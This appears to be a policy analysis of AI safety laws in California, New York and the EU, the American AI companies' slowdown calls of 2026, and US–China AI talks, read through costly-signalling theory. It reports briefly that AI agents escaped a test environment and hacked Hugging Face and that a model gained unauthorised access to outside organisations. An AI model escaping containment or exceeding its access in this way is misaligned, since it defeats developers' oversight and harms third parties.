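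A foreign government can read the published frameworks, though companies may black out trade secrets and security details. It can't read the incident reports or the assessments of internal use, which the law exempts from public disclosure. From January 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary of incidents.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law was tougher at first, but its final version is close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to change it. She complained that the first version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk says that from 1 January 2027 developers will have to file disclosures,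 publish detailed plans for managing risk and report safety incidents.

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the new maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the burden on developers could grow.

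A statute isn't always more durable than an executive order. New York rewrote the RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it, before any company had to comply, while Biden's executive order on AI lasted almost 15 months.

### The European Union's AI Act

The chapter of the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Providers must document these models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act's preamble mentions problems of human control and models that copy themselves. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that most major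 AI companies have agreed to follow a code of practice on how to comply, but the code isn't binding.

The EU gave companies plenty of time to comply. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, could not enforce the chapter until 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale in August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing a separate part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI such as hiring.

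Breaking the European Union's law can cost a developer far more than breaking California's or New York's. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $20 billion could pay $600 million, which equals California's maximum fine for 600 separate violations. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or order its withdrawal, which neither state law allows. But a company that lost the European market could keep training the same model in the United States.

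The first test of these powers followed security incidents in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

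Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month, though the decision could slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Commission may lack the power to punish either company. The Act exempts research and testing before release, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt it. If those lawyers are right, the Act does not cover a model that escapes before release, which is when a government that fears catastrophe would most want to intervene.

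The questions to the companies are nonetheless better evidence of European concern than the text of the Act. The Commission's first known enforcement effort concerns AI systems that got out of their developers' control, even though it could have concentrated on copyright or consumer complaints. But a government that did not fear AI catastrophe would also worry about hacking.

### Binding one's own companies and other people's

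Europe has few frontier AI companies, so its rules mostly burden American ones. Chatham House reports that critics fault European policymakers for regulating heavily without "skin in the game". A law that slows another country's companies is weak evidence that a government fears AI catastrophe, because an ambitious government would also want to slow them.

The following invented figures illustrate what happens when the EU and the United States each adopt the same strict limit on frontier models. A fearful government values the safety gained at 60, an ambitious one values it at 5, and both value being believed at 50.

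| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to its own developers | 5 | 85 |
| Cost of getting new products later | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of foreign retaliation | 10 | 0 |
| Total cost | 25 | 95 |
| Net cost to a fearful government | −35 | 35 |
| Net cost to an ambitious government | 20 | 90 |
| Which kind adopts the limit? | Both | Only the fearful one |

The limit has the same wording in the United States and Europe, but it meets the separating condition only in the United States. A rival should therefore consider where the restricted companies are based, as well as how strict the law is.

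European politics offers some support for this reasoning. According to Chatham House, France and Germany lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for foundation models because they were worried about competitiveness. Both countries had young AI companies that they hoped would catch up with the Americans. Their opposition to requirements that might have hurt those companies suggests that the governments would mind holding them back.

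European leaders take on some political and economic risk by keeping their AI rules. Chatham House describes a retreat from safety towards competitiveness, driven by pressure from industry, worries about growth and fear of an American backlash. The EU's decision to keep the chapter on powerful models despite these pressures is modest evidence that some European officials take AI's risks seriously. But the chapter also serves copyright holders and consumers, and gives Brussels some influence over technology that Europe mostly imports, so the EU would have had reasons to keep it even if its officials did not fear catastrophe.

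The two American states differ in the same way. California mainly binds its own companies, which pay taxes and employ people there, while New York mainly binds companies based in California. A costly law would therefore show more conviction in California than in New York. But even if California banned the training of new models, Beijing would learn little about the views of the people who command the American armed forces and set export controls.

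### Washington's campaign against state laws

The federal government has spent much of the past two years trying to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, Republicans in Congress tried again to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). On 11 December Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a light national standard. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes his complaint about "50 discordant State" standards.

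The order did not stop the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and by June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Congress can override state law by passing a federal law, which lawyers call pre-emption, but a president can't do so by order alone. EPIC, an American privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that it was still doing so.

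A bill in Congress would be a more serious threat to the state laws. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, federal law would require independent audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

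*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July members of both parties introduced a separate bill containing the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports. Neither measure appears to have become law. If Congress passed a pre-emption law, SB 53 would stop applying wherever federal law overrode it, because one of its own clauses provides for this. A rival would then have seen a statute lose its force without any vote in the state that passed it.

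Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. According to Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, many members of the new Congress want strict AI rules, but any bill would need to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. A law that only blocked state AI laws now looks harder to pass, and so does a strict national law, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

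If Congress overrode a veto on AI limits, it would send an unusually informative signal. Many Republicans would have to defy their own president, so a rival could infer that both parties feared AI and that the limits would probably outlast the next election. But the rival would also know that the president who had to enforce the law had opposed it.

### Testing by invitation

No federal statute yet requires developers to test frontier models before release, and Trump's scheme of June 2026 is voluntary. The order's history shows how much weight he gave to speed. He cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May, saying he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of early access instead of 30,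 according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The final order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licences or permits for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people involved had pushed for compulsory testing, but that David Sacks, an influential adviser outside the White House, secured a voluntary scheme. Foreign governments could see only the weak measure that was adopted, not the support for a stronger one.

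In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarized one of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The federal government's resistance to state laws is evidence about what it believes. SB 53 requires companies to do little more than publish their plans and report accidents, and a government that greatly feared losing control of AI would have had little reason to fight it. Trump said he objected to a patchwork of state rules. A president who feared losing control of AI might also prefer a single national law, but would presumably have proposed a strong one. Trump has instead ruled out permits and relied on the companies' goodwill.

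### What Beijing could infer

No Chinese official or analyst seems to have publicly treated these laws as evidence that Americans or Europeans fear AI catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that the laws have persuaded no one in China, because Chinese specialists may have discussed the question privately or in legal journals that few foreigners read. Still, there is no known case of one of these laws making a Chinese policymaker more willing to believe that Western fears are real.

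The state laws give a Chinese reader a little evidence about what future American governments might do. Newsom and Hochul are both Democrats, and a Democratic president might sign a national version of their laws. But the laws show only that Democratic governors will accept transparency rules that burden companies little. Lawmakers had already softened the bills, or agreed to soften them, when the governors signed, so a Chinese reader couldn't tell whether either governor would accept a limit that slowed American companies.

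### What a convincing law would contain

A law that worked as a strong signal would differ from the existing ones in almost every respect:

| | The three existing laws | A strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that bear most of the cost | Californian ones | The country's own leading developers |
| Main duty | Assess, publish and report | Stop training or using a model that passes a danger threshold |
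| Who sets the threshold | Largely the developer | A public agency |
| Who checks | Mostly the developer; in Europe, also the AI Office | Independent inspectors with access to unreleased models |
| Worst penalty | $1 million in California, $3 million in New York; in Europe, 3 per cent of sales and loss of the market | An order to halt development |

To show that a country's leaders fear AI catastrophe, a limit would have to come from the national government, because rivals care about that government's intentions. The limit would also need to cover training and internal use, since an ambitious government could willingly ban only the release of the most powerful systems and keep them for itself.

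Audits alone would not be enough to prove that a government fears AI catastrophe. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the national government would require American companies to undergo audits twice a year, which would be a better signal than SB 53. But the industry would get a three-year break from state laws in exchange, and an ambitious government might accept that trade to help its companies. The audits would be much more persuasive if failing one stopped a training run.

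Rivals would also need to see that the limit was working. Published inspection reports would help, though a suspicious government might not trust another country's inspectors. Foreign inspectors would be more convincing but much riskier, because they could learn how to build the models. Chatham House judges that China could not accept checks that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, so an American government that opened its laboratories should not expect China to do the same.

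Legislators can make such a law hard to undo, but not permanent, since one Congress can't prevent the next from repealing it. They might also hesitate to pass it without an escape clause. A clause that lifted the limit if a Chinese company crossed the same threshold would reduce the exploitation dilemma, because China could not use the pause to pull far ahead. But an ambitious government would then give up less by passing the law, since it could wait until China was about to reach the threshold and drop the limit a few months later.

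## The American AI companies' slowdown of September 2026 and China's response

In September 2026 the heads of three rival American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Chinese state media called this an attempt to hold China back, and the foreign ministry complained of "fear-mongering". The episode can't directly show whether the American government fears AI, because the call came from companies and President Trump dismissed it within two days. It does show how a rival responds when professed fear comes with demands aimed at that rival.

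### From a staff letter to an essay

A group of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the whole industry deliberately. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

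Signing seems to have carried little risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and that the two companies endorsed the letter within a day. The policy researchers Fist and Khan later put the number of signatories at more than 1,300. The letter is more useful for explaining why nobody had slowed down alone. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to.

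Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could gain that time together "without sacrificing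 commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

That reassurance may have helped with American readers, but it weakened the essay as a costly signal, because Amodei was promising Americans that they would not have to give up their lead.

### What the companies gave up

It is hard to identify anything OpenAI gave up. After the Hugging Face breach it locked away the research prototype involved, but it says it never intended to release that model. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company was considering slowing down and had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. The Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times dates Astra's release to early September, so the delay probably lasted only days. Altman later told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed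 its development before and would do so again, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), but foreign governments cannot easily check this.

Anthropic did more, though most of it came later. On 30 November Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. After training each model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.

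Six weeks is a real loss in the race between American companies, which Amodei described as rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic gave up nearly half of that gap. The 14-day wait is much less impressive, because it is only 16 to 23 per cent of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants as a legal minimum for everyone.

Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. The rise may have been unrelated to the slowdown, or investors may prefer a company that avoids disasters. But if caution raises a company's value, an executive who cares only about money would also be cautious, so a rival has weaker evidence that the company fears catastrophe.

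### Why Beijing might not separate company from state

A company can reveal only its own beliefs, so even if Anthropic's leaders are sincerely afraid, that doesn't show that the people who command the American armed forces share their fear. On 14 September Trump, the commander-in-chief, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China.

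A Chinese official could still doubt that Anthropic and Washington are separate. In June the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Anthropic had also told the Senate that AI companies have a responsibility to put American national security first (Chhabra 2025). Chhabra, who testified for the company, had earlier worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House.

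Other evidence suggests that Anthropic and the government are often at odds. In the same month, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, and the dispute became public. But this would hardly reassure Beijing. If Washington can compel Anthropic when it chooses, it can use any lead the company has and end the company's voluntary restraint.

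### Restraint together with chip controls

The part of Amodei's essay that most angered Chinese readers was about China. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted it to stop chip smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model.

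According to the Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he wrote that the purpose of these measures was to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He called those years the period when AI would matter most geopolitically.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei argued that American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allowed. If they slowed down more, he said, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and would then either run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid or succeed and give China military dominance.

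Sorting the proposals by who would bear the cost shows why the essay looked suspicious from Beijing:

| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | Would an ambitious state want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside AI companies | American companies | Probably not for its own sake |
| Shared limits within democracies | American companies | Probably not |
| Limits agreed with China | Companies in both countries | Only if they preserved an American lead |
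| No sales of advanced chips or chip-making equipment | Chinese AI companies and American suppliers | Yes |
| Action against smuggling and distillation | Chinese companies | Yes |

Chip controls cost American suppliers sales, but an ambitious state would accept that loss to weaken its main competitor, so the loss is not evidence that a government fears AI catastrophe. The controls were also the easiest part of the plan for Washington to carry out because it already had some in place, while the limits on American companies still needed an agreement that did not exist.

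In the sequel, Amodei again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei asked Congress to pass as part of his China policy: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

### What Chinese speakers said

Asked on 14 September about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger the United States, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. He did not say that the risks were imaginary, and in the remarks quoted in the press he did not accuse the companies of faking their concern.

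The commerce ministry may not have responded to the essay. Stan, citing the Global Times, reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But the Global Times article says that the ministry was answering American accusations about distillation, and dates the statement to several days before the essay came out. Stan seems to have confused two disputes that involve the same American demand.

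The Global Times was far harsher than the foreign ministry. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true agenda was to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global governance of the technology. The editorial dismissed an American's appeal to the fear of runaway AI but used the same fear in its own argument, saying that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control".

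A few days later, the Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued more carefully that a company that truly believed in slowing down would act accordingly. This is the basic test of costly signalling, and in mid-September Anthropic was failing it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the essay appeared the day after reports of its plan to raise $100 billion. It had also agreed to buy computing power worth hundreds of billions of dollars, including $45 billion from Nscale, $35 billion from Lambda and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years.

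Those contracts are less damning than they look, because a company that slows the training of new models still needs computers to serve its customers and study safety. But the contracts would also let the company speed up again whenever it liked, and in September it had not yet announced any delay in training. The newspaper's criticism was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and the six-week delay partly answers it.

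The outside experts the Global Times interviewed stressed different motives. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thought Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models to protect his business, because Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, saw a contradiction between asking for China's cooperation and trying to slow China down. Liu Dian, of Fudan University, argued that testing and audits would burden small companies more than the leaders.

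Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, offered a psychological explanation. He said that once people believe a technology will decide the fate of civilisation, they start to regard its maker as "strategic infrastructure", which increases the company's value and its influence on policy. But he warned that long-term risks deserved to be taken seriously.

A state-backed newspaper chose all of these people to interview and published their comments in English for foreign readers. The comments are good evidence of how Beijing wanted the essay to look, but weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders privately concluded. Critics outside China were suspicious too. The Global Times quoted David Sacks, the former White House AI official, who called the proposal "regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the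 commercial race at the time and objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

### An older quarrel over chips

Chinese suspicion had built up over four years of chip controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It argued mainly that the Chinese military could use the chips, and also cited human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

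Anthropic later took up the same cause. In December 2025 Chhabra told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies had a commanding lead and another in which China was close behind. It urged policymakers to secure the lead by tightening chip controls, disrupting distillation and speeding up AI adoption in democracies. Four months later its chief executive again asked for chip controls and action against distillation, this time as part of a plan to slow AI down.

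Seen from Beijing, the chip controls had hardly changed, but the reasons given for them had multiplied. American officials and companies had defended them as a way to restrain the Chinese army, to stay ahead, and now to make time for safety. All three reasons could be sincere, but someone who already wanted the controls for the first two would have supported them without the third, so a Chinese observer could learn little from hearing it.

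Beijing had been gathering support from countries with their own worries about access to technology. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presented the body to developing countries as a way to share AI and prevent a few American companies from dominating it. In September Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

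Some people outside that group shared the concern. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the same meeting that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. His company had suffered the breach that helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown.

### Fearing both AI and China

An ambitious American government could easily have adopted Amodei's programme by expressing alarm, tightening chip controls at once, and leaving the slowdown to negotiations that might never succeed. Chinese critics were right that the essay alone was not enough to tell such a government from a frightened one.

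Their argument was weaker when they treated chip controls as proof of bad faith. A state can fear both AI and a Chinese lead in AI. If it believes that careless developers could lose control of their systems, it will want fewer careless developers, in China as much as at home. It may also want a bigger lead so that it can slow down without falling behind, which would be one way around the exploitation dilemma. Amodei made roughly this argument, and it is internally consistent.

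Some invented numbers show what a rival could and could not learn. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead, and tighter chip controls would add another six months. Both an ambitious government and a fearful one would impose the controls. The ambitious one would keep the whole 15-month lead, while the fearful one would then slow its companies by six months, returning the lead to nine.

| | Ambitious government | Fearful government |
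|---|---|---|
| Lead at the start | 9 months | 9 months |
| Gained through chip controls | 6 months | 6 months |
| Given up by slowing down | 0 | 6 months |
| Lead at the end | 15 months | 9 months |

Only the slowdown distinguishes a government that fears AI catastrophe from one that doesn't, but Beijing would notice the export controls on chips first. Chinese companies feel a chip shortage directly, whereas Beijing would have to take an American company's word that it had postponed a training run.

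Amodei's argument also depends on a judgement about China that many Chinese readers would reject. Shultz complains that Amodei implied, without evidence, that people in China do not worry about losing control of AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in mid-November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown. The same post reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", so Amodei had some reason to worry about what Chinese developers would do while Americans waited.

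The *Qiushi* article suggests that Chinese officials who rejected Amodei's essay may still have agreed that AI could escape control, but thought he was using that danger against them.

### Hawks, doves and unwelcome evidence

Some Chinese officials would have distrusted even a much larger sacrifice. If they react like the Americans whom Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun surveyed about Iran, a larger sacrifice would reassure hawks in Beijing less than doves, who already favoured working with Washington. It could still matter if the doves were losing an argument because they lacked evidence.

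Another Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), presents reasoning similar to the hawks'. It quotes Chinese experts who thought that American executives calling for a slowdown and American officials refusing one both aimed to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that "No company will actually slow down" and said that each company wanted the others to slow down while it kept going.

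The experts had a point about motives, since both the executives and the officials said that America should stay ahead. But if a call for restraint and a refusal of restraint both count as signs of containment, an observer can learn nothing from either. Only Ma's prediction could be tested, and Anthropic's postponement of its next model is evidence against it, though from only one company and for a short time. Anyone who thinks the delay was staged could dismiss that evidence too.

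The essay's language probably made things worse. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that Amodei could hardly expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat, though the writer concedes that the study did not cover political leaders. Softer words would have been just as easy to say insincerely, but they would have given hawks in Beijing less to quote.

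### What Beijing could have believed more easily

Anthropic could have acted before it appealed to others. The September essay contained a promise about evaluators and a long list of things other people should do, and the training delay became public 11 weeks later. If Amodei had announced a postponed model in September and dealt with chip policy elsewhere, Chinese critics, who pointed out that Anthropic had sacrificed nothing, would have had to explain a sacrifice. Announcing the delay long before or after a share sale would also have removed the simplest commercial explanation for it.

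A bigger change would have been to relax some chip controls in return for verified limits on Chinese training. An ambitious American state would hate to make that offer because it values the controls most, while a fearful one might accept the loss if it made Chinese projects safer. China could take the chips and then drop the limits, and nobody can recall chips once they are installed. Selling them in small batches, each dependent on the result of the last inspection, would reduce that risk but not remove it. Only the US government could make such an offer, and Amodei was asking it to do the opposite.

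The evaluators are supposed to confirm that a company keeps its safety commitments, so they could in principle also confirm a delay in training to foreign observers. But Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator was METR, an American organisation. Beijing would find the evaluators more convincing if they included specialists from a country that neither side distrusts.

Some American researchers wanted a much stronger gesture. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating an international deal. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, largely because he expects authoritarian states to use the time to get ahead.

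Even a pause at Anthropic would have left the Chinese government unsure whether the US government feared an AI catastrophe. Other American companies could have carried on, and the president had just said that he wanted to keep the country's lead. A limit set by the national government would have been better evidence than either a company's pause or the state laws on AI.

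## The Trump–Xi talks on AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Their governments agreed to discuss AI's dangers and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither government publicly agreed to limit its own AI companies, and neither seems to have imposed new limits on them in the weeks around the autumn meetings.

### From Beijing to Washington

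Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May was the first by an American president in nine years, and it came during a quarrel over AI. The White House had accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The leaders agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and announced new channels for dialogue. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, but DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

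In the September talks, the American side made a more specific proposal, that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The heads of leading American AI companies had just called for a slowdown. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. The subject came up during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

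Trump was less cooperative in public. On 24 September, a few hours before he and Xi spoke at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi then said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg points out that speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before, and that the phrase let Beijing present itself as the responsible party.

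The agreement that followed set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason not to rely on either government's account of what the other accepted.

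Neither government explained what would count as an incident. It is also unclear what each would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides wanted different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Four weeks later the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

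### An hour in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said that the next meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such an exchange could have involved a real sacrifice, but neither government seems to have reported that the exchange took place.

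Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

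Neither point appears in the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong (2026) for Guangming Online.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Both leaders want at least a minimum, not yet defined | No mention |
| Military decisions | Humans must always take part | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general | Not among the results Trump and Bessent described | Xi called for both countries to ensure it |
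| Further cooperation on AI | Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods | Xi wanted closer communication on security risks; Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence" |

Xi may well have agreed to more than his officials published, since such accounts are always selective. But a government that wanted others to hold it to a promise would normally put the promise in writing. The peace declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin the same day was another opportunity to do so. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's subjects as UN reform, fuel, the immunity of officials and the danger of nuclear war, but not AI.

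The November round of the dialogue is doubtful as a separate event, because neither government seems to have announced one by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. In that case, AI was one topic in an hour-long conversation that also covered trade, farm purchases, Iran and Taiwan. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

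### What each government did at home

On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump also told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. According to the White House press pool, quoted in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The difference matters to a foreign analyst because a president who rejects only global rules could still bind his own companies. "Globalist" fits better with his September speech to the UN, where he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

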